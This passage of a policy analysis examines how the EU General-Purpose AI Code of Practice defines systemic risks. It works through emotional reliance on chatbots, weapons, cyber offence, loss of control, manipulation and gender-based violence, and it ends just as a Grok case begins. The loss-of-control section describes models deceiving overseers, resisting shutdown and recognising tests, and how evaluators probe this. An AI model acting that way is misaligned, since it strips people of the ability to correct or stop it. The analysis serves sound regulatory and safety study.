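The Code doesn't say how many of the six characteristics a risk needs or how much each one counts. A risk could have all six and still not be systemic because it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. In principle, a risk could also be systemic with none of them. In *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss complains more generally that the final Code cut back the detail on risk assessment in favour of general principles, leaving "a lack of clarity".

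The first contributing characteristic also overlaps with the specificity condition. On the level reading, a risk is specific only if the most advanced models make it markedly worse, so every specific risk already grows with capability. The characteristic still has some use on that reading, because it covers increases too small or gradual to make a risk specific.

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 sources of risk in three groups. Fourteen are capabilities, or things a model can do. They include hacking, helping with weapons, persuading people, planning far ahead, evading human oversight, copying itself, automating AI research and controlling physical systems. Ten are propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as making up facts, ignoring the law, seeking power or colluding with other models. The remaining thirteen are affordances and other circumstances, meaning what the model's set-up and surroundings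 make possible. They include its access to tools, its number of users, how easily someone can remove its safeguards, and whether people use it for tasks it isn't suited to.

Social harms feature more prominently among the sources of risk in Appendix 1.3 than among the four specified risks. The capabilities include any that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and the propensities include "discriminatory bias". Bias in a model is a source of risk, while the risk itself might be that employers across Europe unfairly reject thousands of applicants because of it. Hacker and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that the Code recognises made-up facts as a potential systemic risk, since Appendix 1.3 lists the tendency to make up facts as a possible cause of one.

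Being listed also does not show that a capability is "high-impact". Hacker and colleagues rely on the Code's list of capabilities as evidence that the relevant capabilities are narrow and advanced, but the list also includes processing text, images, audio and video, which many ordinary models can do.

The third step is the decision itself, for which Measure 2.1 gives no further instructions. Privacy, for instance, is among the examples in Appendix 1.1, but Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that this triggers no automatic duty. A provider has to deal with a privacy risk only if it meets the conditions in the Act's definition.

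### What follows once a risk counts as systemic

Under Measure 2.2, the signatory first writes scenarios of how the harm from each systemic risk could come about. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a small criminal group using the model to break into hospital networks. The signatory then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of figures or a label such as "moderate".

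Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release. A company can skip this step if the model is no riskier, for the harm in question, than another model that qualifies as a safe point of comparison. It can also skip it if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, but then it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

Measure 4.1 governs how the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory normally defines systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. In cyber offence, for example, a model might reach the first tier if it can exploit known flaws and the second if it can find and exploit new ones without help. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the scale leaves room for a further increase. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate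 a model and safeguards can fail.

Measure 4.2 allows the signatory to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict, delay or withdraw the model, and then return to identifying risks. This cycle continues until every identified risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

| | Specified risk | Provider-identified risk | Risk found not to be systemic |
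|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Required | Required | Not required |
| Model evaluations | Required | Required | Not required |
| Test of acceptability | Capability tiers | Capability tiers, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk | None |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Required, with two exceptions | Not required |
| Decision to release | Only if the risk is acceptable | Only if the risk is acceptable | No effect |
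| Reporting to the AI Office | Results, and reasons for accepting the risk | The same, plus how the signatory identified the risk | The identification process, and any serious incidents |

Once a provider has identified a risk as systemic, it has to treat that risk almost exactly like one of the four specified risks. The main effect of listing a risk is therefore that providers can no longer decide it isn't systemic. If gender-based violence became a specified risk, for example, every signatory would have to assess it, and the AI Office would no longer have to argue with each company about whether it met the definition.

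Listing a risk also makes capability tiers compulsory, which could be a disadvantage for some social harms. A signatory can rank models by their ability to write malware, but would have trouble ranking them by an "ability" to discriminate, since discrimination usually comes from an unintended tendency. For provider-identified risks, Measure 4.1 allows "other appropriate" criteria, such as a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between how the model treats men and women.

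Even for a specified risk, a signatory doesn't have to add safeguards if the risk is already acceptable. Under the Code, each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify its choice to the AI Office.

Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will consider unlisted harms, because the Code focuses so clearly on the four listed risks. The reporting rules let the AI Office check this to some extent. The Model Report must describe how the signatory looked for risks of all five types, and the signatory must keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks for them. But the Code doesn't expressly require the report to name each rejected risk and explain why it was rejected, so if a signatory gives only a short, general description, the AI Office might not notice a weak argument until it asks for more.

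A rejection isn't permanent, because signatories must repeat the full process before they release each new model, with some allowance for earlier work that is still valid. They must also repeat it if something, such as a serious incident or a major change in how people use the model, seriously undermines their reasons for considering the current risks acceptable.

### A worked example: emotional reliance on chatbots

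Some people treat a chatbot as a friend, a partner or a therapist. The chatbot may comfort them, but it may also draw them away from other people or give them bad advice in a crisis. These harms mostly fall outside the specified risk of harmful manipulation, which concerns the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, so a signatory would have to apply the three steps to them.

Harm to chatbot users' mental health would easily get onto the initial list, because public mental health is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1 and there are figures on how many people might be affected. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users had conversations indicating heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. It also estimated that, in a given week, another 0.15 percent had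 conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

*AI and systemic risk*, by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 800 million. The percentages would then mean about 1.2 million people with signs of emotional attachment, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. These numbers are worldwide, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal in any given week even without using a chatbot. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are difficult to detect and measure.

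Research on how chatbots affect their users is mixed. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, because those users had less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, which weakens the result despite a statistical correction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), other studies find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on emotional dependence.

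In the second step, the signatory would find that several contributing characteristics apply. The harm grows as more people use the model, and it can compound if people who see less of their friends rely even more on the chatbot. A suicide is irreversible. It is less clear that the harm happens quickly, since attachment usually takes time. The signatory would probably note the model's persuasiveness, its number of users and the use of a general assistant as a therapist as possible sources of the risk.

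Two reasonable providers could disagree at the third step, especially about specificity. One could argue that people grow more attached to the most advanced models because those models hold longer, more fluent and more personal conversations. The increase in risk would then come directly from high-impact capabilities.

The other provider could reply that newer models seem safer. In mental health emergencies, GPT-5 gave unsatisfactory responses over 25 percent less often than GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, and it was also better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, which cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The provider could add that the companion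 app Replika attracted devoted users years before ChatGPT existed, and that the OpenAI and MIT study linked bad outcomes to the amount of use, which isn't a capability.

The test results are limited evidence of whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, because they compare models as OpenAI released them, after safety training. A newer model could carry more underlying risk and still score better because the company had worked harder on its safeguards. To find out, a provider would need to compare old and new models with as few safeguards as possible, over conversations lasting weeks or months.

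The providers could also disagree about the impact on the Union market. If one in ten ChatGPT users lived in the EU, about 120,000 people there would show signs of emotional attachment. One provider might consider this a significant effect on public health, while the other might answer that attachment isn't an injury and that nobody knows how often it leads to one.

*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) observes that people seek emotional support both from companion apps and from general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. One model's behaviour could therefore affect people through several products in the value chain. A signatory's assessment has to cover foreseeable products as well as the model itself. This limits how far a provider could object that the danger comes from product design, for example from an app that gives the chatbot a name, a personality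 and a romantic role. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 also targets the design of chatbots that minors can use, according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026).

The provider that counted the harm as systemic would have to write scenarios, which might include an isolated student who talks to the model every night for six months and gradually stops seeing friends. Capability tiers would fit this risk badly, because much depends on how the model tends to respond and how long people use it. The provider could instead set a maximum rate of unsatisfactory responses, which companies can already measure. In OpenAI's tests, the October update raised the share of responses that followed the company's rules from 27 to 92 percent for psychosis and from 77 to 91 percent for suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT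 safeguards for mental health conversations*. The provider would have to justify its chosen rate to the AI Office.

The provider that rejected the harm would have none of these duties. It could still test for the harm voluntarily. OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in its models' safety tests, as heise online's *ChatGPT* reports, which a company can do without calling the risk systemic. But the Code wouldn't stop the provider from dropping a voluntary test or releasing a model that had failed one.

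It would also have to report serious incidents. If it had good reason to suspect that its model had led to a death, it would have 10 days from learning of the model's involvement to tell the AI Office. For serious harm to someone's mental health, it would have 15 days. It would have to take those incidents into account the next time it compiled its list of risks.

### Precaution and good faith

Two recitals in the chapter address this kind of doubt. One recognises the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty alone isn't a reason to delay protective action. In the other, signatories accept that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks. In the mental-health example, a provider would have to consider how many people may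 rely on chatbots in a year or two, and it couldn't reject the harm merely because studies disagree.

Precaution helps less with the specificity condition. A growing number of users makes the harm larger, but it doesn't show that the most advanced models cause it. A cautious provider could treat limited evidence that they do as enough. But if good evidence showed that old and new models were equally harmful, precaution couldn't justify treating the condition as met.

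Under the other recital, signatories should interpret unclear parts of Appendix 1 "in good faith" in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. They should also read the whole chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. A provider would have trouble claiming good faith if it ignored its own usage data, or chose the narrowest reading of every condition to avoid running tests. But good faith doesn't settle an honest disagreement about emotional reliance, because the recital refers both providers to Article 3(65), and they disagree about what it means.

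A further recital in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) affects how thoroughly a provider must investigate a harm before dismissing it. Signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A quick literature review might be enough to dismiss a far-fetched harm, but it would hardly be enough for emotional reliance, because the literature is divided and the provider has records of how people use its chatbot.

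These recitals guide how signatories apply the Measures but don't add separate commitments. Signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act, so the AI Office could resolve much of the disagreement by explaining how to compare old and new models.

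## Which four harms must every signatory assess, and why those four?

Appendix 1.4 of the Code defines each of the four specified systemic risks in a short paragraph. If a harm falls outside these definitions, the signatory puts it through the three-step procedure and can conclude that it isn't systemic.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter, this risk is that a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials. A model can do this by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the damage they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

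The definition covers a model that helps someone with no laboratory training work out why their attempts to grow a dangerous pathogen keep failing, because an untrained person would otherwise lack this help. It doesn't cover a model that explains how vaccines work, since that doesn't lower any barrier significantly. Help with conventional explosives isn't covered either, however many people the bomb could kill, because the definition includes only four kinds of weapon. A signatory would have to consider explosives separately, as a possible risk to public security.

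The Code doesn't specify a baseline for "significantly". The natural comparison is with a person who has only a search engine. Researchers test this directly in "uplift" studies, in which one group works with a model and another without it. A written test is easier to run. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked practical questions about virology laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3, now several generations old, scored 44 percent on the test. But a written test measures knowledge, and someone who knows what went wrong in an experiment may still lack the skill to fix it.

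### Cyber offence

The second definition covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. It mentions models that find software flaws automatically, write code to exploit them, and help attackers operate on a larger scale.

If a criminal gang used a model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and then broke into fifty hospitals, that would clearly fall under the definition of cyber offence. A man who gets a chatbot's help to put spyware on his former partner's phone would fall outside it. His victim may suffer badly, but the definition concerns what the model adds to major attacks, and this one has a single target and needs little sophistication.

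Evaluators often build a replica of a company's network and count how many steps of an attack a model can complete without help. The March 2025 draft of the Code gave an example of a model that would be unacceptable without strong security because it could fully automate attacks as large as those of a well-resourced state, at no more than the cost of human experts.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers got into only a few of their targets, and the model sometimes gave them login details that didn't work.

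### Loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition lists possible causes, including a model having goals that differ from what people intended, deceiving its overseers, or creating or improving other AI models on its own.

An AI agent that kept pursuing its task after its operators tried to stop it would meet the definition. A chatbot that gave thousands of people the wrong dose of a medicine would not, because its provider could still correct or withdraw it. An agent that attacked a bank on a criminal's instructions would count as a cyber risk instead, at least if it did only what the criminal wanted.

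The March 2025 draft limited the definition to failures that might cause large-scale threats to safety or security, or other systemic risks. The final version omits this wording, so any requirement of scale has to come from Article 3(65) of the AI Act.

Evaluators test for this risk by giving a model a task in a simulated workplace and a chance to get around an instruction, then observing what it does. The results are hard to interpret if the model recognises the simulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use than it used to be.

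### Harmful manipulation

The fourth definition is the most restrictive about who the victims are. It covers the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, but only if the targets are "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The distortion can use persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual.

The Code doesn't define "large populations" or "high-stakes decision-makers". A large population could presumably be the voters of a country or the members of a religious minority. The definition of harmful manipulation refers to conversations of several turns and to personalised targeting, so a million private conversations, each adapted to one voter, would count even though no two voters receive the same message. Manipulating a single high-stakes decision-maker is also enough. Examples might be a minister deciding whether to send troops, or an engineer who can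 switch off a power grid. A judge in an ordinary divorce case is harder to classify, since the stakes are high for the family but not for the public.

The definition of harmful manipulation doesn't cover manipulating one private person. If an abusive man uses a chatbot to write messages that persuade his former partner to come back, he is targeting neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker. The case is harder if thousands of men do this independently. The model has helped each of them and there are many victims, but no one is targeting those victims as a population, so a signatory could reasonably treat this as outside the definition too.

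The word "strategic" also excludes some harms. For example, a model that repeats a gender stereotype learned from its training data influences many people, but nobody is using the model to pursue an aim.

The definition ends with a sentence on how manipulative capabilities could undermine democracy and fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics". Protected characteristics are attributes such as sex, ethnic origin, religion and disability, and discrimination law forbids unequal treatment based on them. The sentence describes what the capabilities could lead to and doesn't remove the limit on targets, so exploiting a protected characteristic isn't enough on its own to bring a case into the category. The category would cover a campaign that used women's fears about their safety to keep them from voting, but not a fraudster who exploited one disabled man.

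This clause had more weight in the March draft, which listed the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics as a form of harmful manipulation, alongside "large-scale fraud". The final text doesn't mention fraud. Mass fraud could still qualify, since it deceives many people into acting differently, but signatories now have to interpret the text to reach that conclusion.

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion before and after they talk to a model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues did this with about 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. They found that additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than model size or personalisation.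 The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The Code's classification of manipulation as a systemic risk is harder to justify if a small model with the right training can persuade nearly as well as a large one, because the risk is then less clearly specific to the most advanced models. A signatory couldn't use that argument to avoid assessing manipulation, which the Code has already classified as systemic, but it could use it against an unlisted harm.

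### From six risks to four

The first draft of the Code, which the European Commission published on 14 November 2024, listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic. The table tracks those six risks, and two harms that were never on the main list, across the four versions.

| Harm | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed, now with accidents | Listed |
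| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Possible cause of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Listed, with disinformation | Listed, if large-scale and harmful | Listed, if it causes significant harm on a large scale | Listed, with the limit on targets |
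| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed, except for deliberate misuse | Discrimination "for potential consideration" | Discrimination among the examples to draw upon |
| Privacy violations | Example of a further risk that signatories "may" identify | Signatories commit to considering it | "For potential consideration" | Among the examples to draw upon |
| Child sexual abuse material and NCII | Open question | Signatories commit to considering it | "For potential consideration" | Among the examples to draw upon |
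| Number of listed risks | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

When the drafters published the first draft, they hadn't decided how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images (NCII). In a feedback survey titled *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office asked participants how the list should deal with this material and which other risks to prioritise adding. Each answer was limited to 500 characters.

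The survey drew 354 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024. In that draft, the chairs made automated AI research part of another category. The change made sense because faster AI research isn't a harm in itself, but can cause harm if developers produce dangerous models before anyone knows how to control them.

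The chairs kept discrimination on the list in December but defined it more narrowly. It had to come from the model's own tendencies, as when many companies use hiring software built on a biased model that rejects job applicants. Discrimination by a person who deliberately used a model for that purpose would not count. The chairs also moved the two kinds of sexual images to a separate list of risks that signatories would commit to considering.

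The major change came in March 2025, when the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed four "selected" risks and put discrimination alongside privacy and sexual images on a separate list headed "for potential consideration".

The risks on this second list were only partly optional, though critics described them as optional. The March draft required a signatory to add any other systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee from its model, provided that the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. But the draft didn't require a systematic search for such risks, and the chairs wrote in a note that the Code could accommodate further risks that providers "may choose to assess". A company that didn't want to look for discrimination could have cited that sentence.

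The final text requires the search, through the procedure in Measure 2.1. After March, the chairs also added capabilities that threaten fundamental rights to the sources of systemic risk, and added public mental health and concentrated power to the examples. The final Code is closer to the December version than to the March one because signatories again have to consider the wider harms. But the chairs did not put discrimination back among the specified risks, so the list of risks that signatories can't reject is one shorter than in December.

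In an information box in the December draft, the AI Office suggested that the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code. The lists stayed in the Code, so a voluntary document now contains the most detailed official account of a legal term that applies to all providers.

### The reasons for choosing these four

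Appendix 1.4 explains the choice in one sentence, which refers to the types, nature and sources of systemic risk in the other appendices and to the "international approaches" that the AI Act tells the drafters to take into account. The drafts of the Code give more of the reasoning.

The December draft has the fullest set of criteria. Some repeat the Act's definition, such as whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Others concern how the harm unfolds, for example whether it spreads quickly or is irreversible. The chairs also had three practical criteria. The risk had to be sufficiently recognised in major international documents, a model provider had to be able to assess it meaningfully, and existing work had to show that at least parts of it could be assessed.

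The chairs wrote that they had used these criteria to identify the listed risks, and discrimination was one of the five. They may not have required every risk to meet every criterion. But in December they evidently thought discrimination met the criteria well enough overall, and the wording of the Act hadn't changed by March.

In March they explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They said that some of the risks they had left out were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws were better suited to dealing with them. They also deleted the practical criteria, because these might change over time and depend on a signatory's circumstances.

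The specificity condition can justify a short list, and on the level reading it probably should exclude some social harms. It is less helpful in explaining why these four risks qualified. The case for meeting the condition is strong for weapons and cyber offence, where better models give more help. It is reasonable for loss of control, since a model needs considerable skill to evade its operators. It is weaker for manipulation, given what Hackenburg and colleagues found about model size.

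Ease of measurement doesn't explain the choice either. Researchers have tested language models for bias for years. They can give a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare its recommendations. Nobody has an equally simple test for loss of control. Bias is harder to fit into capability tiers, but the chairs could have allowed other criteria for a listed risk, as they did for unlisted ones.

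Company practice probably explains more of the choice. In an explainer published with the March draft, the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using an approach that many companies already followed. By then, leading developers had published safety frameworks, most of which covered weapons and cyberattacks and some of which covered autonomous models. Companies were more likely to sign a voluntary code that built on these frameworks, and they already had staff who could run the tests.

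The chairs' list didn't match every company's, though. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the final Code required signatories to assess harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

### Other lists

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts with government support, covers all four specified risks. It also covers the criminal use of AI-generated content (including fake intimate images), unreliable systems, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy.

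The report uses "systemic risks" for effects on work and autonomy, and classifies the Code's four risks as either malicious use or malfunctions. Under that usage, almost none of the Code's listed risks would be systemic. The difference is one of labels, but it shows that the Code's category can't be derived directly from "international approaches".

The two documents are also not independent, because Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code. The overlap between the documents is therefore weaker evidence of a consensus than agreement between separate groups would be.

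California has a legally binding list. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish how they deal with "catastrophic risk". To qualify, a single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

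- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The California definition includes counterparts to three of the Code's four risks, but not to manipulation. It is also narrower on cyberattacks. An attack that criminals direct themselves, using a model as a tool, may not count because the model doesn't act without human oversight. Under the Code, the same attack would count if it was large and sophisticated enough.

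SB 53 also excludes gradual harms almost entirely. A hundred thousand people might each lose a job interview because of a biased model over several years, but there would be no single incident and no damage to property. The EU definition requires neither, so a European regulator can address harms that California leaves out. The Code does this with one of its four risks, manipulation, which can build up slowly over many conversations.

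### The companies' case for a short list

Developers have several arguments for keeping the list short. Each added harm means more compulsory work before release, so a long list would delay even models that pose little risk. It could also spread a provider's safety staff so thinly that they test everything badly. Developers also have to plan releases months in advance, and with a fixed list they know what to prepare for.

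The drafting record shows that the chairs took such concerns seriously. In the March draft, they made risk tiers optional for unlisted harms, citing feedback that tiers might not suit those harms. They also limited signatories' forecasts to when their models would gain dangerous capabilities, because respondents had said that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict.

These points have some merit, but they concern the burden of assessment, not whether discrimination or sexual abuse meets the legal definition of systemic risk. The Code requires less scrutiny of smaller risks, so even if discrimination had stayed on the list, a signatory with strong evidence that its model posed little risk of it could have kept that part of the assessment short.

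Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025 even though the list was short, arguing that the Code went far beyond the AI Act. More companies might have refused if the Code had a longer list, but there is no way to check.

### The objection that the list neglects fundamental rights

Commenting on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights organisation, called it "backwards" to rank speculative risks above harms that models were already causing. The draft listed discrimination last and omitted privacy violations and sexually abusive content. After discrimination also came off the list, CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that recital 110 of the Act names both discrimination and harm to privacy, yet neither was among the selected risks.

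In late March 2025, sixteen organisations and individuals made the case to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen in an open letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They included the children's rights group 5Rights, the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They supported the letter the Act's negotiators had just sent and focused on what the March draft would mean in practice.

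Their main complaint was that, under the draft, providers would select risks rather than discover them. Outside evaluators would then examine only the risks the provider had selected. If a company that built products on a model asked for information about a risk such as bias, the provider could answer that it hadn't selected that risk. The company would then become responsible for dealing with the harm, even though the Code was meant to hold the model's developer accountable.

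The letter's signatories also answered the arguments for the shorter list. They looked at the company frameworks that the chairs cited and found only one that set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. The signatories argued that existing practice was a poor guide to what the law required if the law was supposed to change what companies did.

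This is a good reply to the argument from convenience. Companies wrote those frameworks voluntarily, before the duties in the AI Act applied, and chose the risks themselves, so the frameworks are better evidence of which tests are feasible than of which harms matter.

Another argument was that rights violations arise mainly in finished products, so the companies that build those products should deal with them. The letter's signatories replied that the risks also depend on how developers train and adjust the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar point by comparing models to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards but don't certify again in every vehicle. The comparison works well for a bias that a model carries into every product, but less well for a hiring tool that discriminates because its maker told it to prefer applicants without career breaks. The model's developer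 can't foresee every such instruction.

Their answer on specificity was the weakest part of the letter. They relied on the negotiators' view that a covered model's risks need no further narrowing, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 3(65). They also cited the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which describes scams, fake intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias and privacy violations as "already well established". This is good evidence that the harms are real, but not that the most advanced models make them markedly worse, since older models may cause them just as easily.

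The final text addresses the main complaint, because signatories must now investigate the wider harms before rejecting them. It doesn't fully address the complaint about outside evaluators, who still test only for risks that the signatory has identified as systemic. If a company decides that discrimination isn't a systemic risk, nobody outside the company has to check for it.

### The objection that the listed risks are remote

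Hugging Face, which runs the largest platform for sharing AI models, made a different criticism in its *EU AI Act* (2024), arguing that the first draft favoured unlikely disasters over probable harms. It considered weapons a remote concern, and loss of control a speculative one with no clear account of how it would happen. It thought manipulation depended too much on context for anyone to test a model for it. In its view, cyber offence and discrimination had a better basis but still raised questions about what a provider should measure.

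Hugging Face thought the main danger was accidental harm from companies rapidly putting immature AI into important services. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had disabled computers around the world, and Hugging Face feared similar failures from AI-written code. It also worried about models that summarise a person's history to help decide on unemployment benefits. If several services used the same model, the same people might lose out each time.

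Hugging Face suspected that the list reflected what large developers were willing to discuss. That put small companies and outside researchers at a disadvantage. Without a scientific consensus on how to test for loss of control, a large laboratory could still produce some relevant-looking results with its own methods, but a small developer that relied on shared research would have nothing to use.

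By March 2025, discrimination was no longer on the compulsory list. Of the four risks that remained, Hugging Face, in *EU AI Act* (2025), accepted only cyber offence as one that developers could measure and reduce. It wanted the other three moved to the list for potential consideration, at least until a review two years later. CDT and Hugging Face both thought the list had the wrong priorities, but the civil-society groups wanted more compulsory risks and Hugging Face wanted fewer.

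On small companies, the chairs replied that very few providers would have these duties. Hugging Face answered that small teams were increasingly building models as good as the best, often from openly shared components. The chairs later warned that many more models would pass the compute threshold, which supports Hugging Face on this point unless the Commission raises the threshold.

A general reply to the objection that these harms are remote is that severity also counts towards risk under the AI Act, so an unlikely catastrophe can still be a large risk. But this reply only works if someone can estimate the probability, and Hugging Face complained that the evidence was too thin for that.

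The evidence on cyber offence is much stronger now. In the 2025 espionage campaign, an AI model did most of the work in attacks on real organisations. Hugging Face had never called this risk remote, and the dispute is now about how large it is and whether defenders gain as much as attackers from the same models.

The charge is weaker now for biological weapons, but it hasn't disappeared. In March 2025 Hugging Face cited a study that found no immediate risk from the language models of the time. Within months, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The virology test also weakens the charge.

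*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a more realistic experiment with less alarming results. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks, with some using AI models and others using only the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but not significantly. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so the result can't rule out a larger effect today. It does show why a high score on a written test doesn't translate directly into an ability to make a weapon.

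For manipulation, experiments have shown that models can change opinions, but not that they have changed an election or a major public decision. Loss of control remains the most disputed of the four. The 2026 report found early signs of the relevant abilities, though not at a level that would let a model escape human control, and experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was.

Hugging Face also complained that work on the listed risks takes resources away from more likely harms. Better evidence about weapons and hacking doesn't settle this complaint, because both kinds of harm can be real, and a safety team that spends a month on virology tests can't spend that month on the software that decides who gets unemployment benefits.

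## Should gender-based violence be a listed systemic risk?

Appendix 1 of the Code never mentions gender-based violence. The closest examples of possible risks, in Appendix 1.1, are child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Signatories must consider both but can decide that neither is systemic. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, lists gender-based violence among the risks that very large platforms must assess.

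Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and gender-based violence only partly overlap. A man can blackmail another man with a fake nude, and a stalker may never make an intimate image. Other examples in Appendix 1.1, such as privacy, discrimination and hateful content, cover some of the gender-based violence that doesn't involve such images. But a signatory still has to combine these examples to see the whole subject, and it could overlook how a model might help someone harass or control a partner.

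### How a general-purpose model can contribute

Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge, in *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, use a UN definition that takes in any act that digital tools help to commit, aggravate or amplify and that is likely to cause harm. The harm can be physical, sexual or psychological, but also social, political or economic. General-purpose models can contribute in several ways:

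- A model that edits pictures can turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a sexual image or video. The abuser can publish it, or threaten to.
- A language model can write hundreds of abusive messages, each worded differently, so that one harasser looks like a crowd.
- A model that imitates voices or writing styles can help someone to pose as the victim, or as a person the victim trusts.
- A model with access to the web can gather scattered details about where someone lives and works, and a chatbot can help an abusive partner to word threats.

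In *Bridging the gap*, a study for the Association for Progressive Communications, Schnidrig (2026) adds false stories that target women because of their gender. She also mentions AI surveillance and location tracking, which attackers in some conflict areas have used against women and their families. Those tools may be specialised systems that the rules on general-purpose models don't cover.

The Code's four specified risks cover very little gender-based violence. A campaign of invented scandals to turn voters against women candidates would count as harmful manipulation because it targets a large population, but abuse of one private person falls outside all four.

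### The Grok case

Most of the recent evidence concerns images, and much of it comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has a public account on the social network X, which xAI also owned. A user could reply to someone else's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same conversation.

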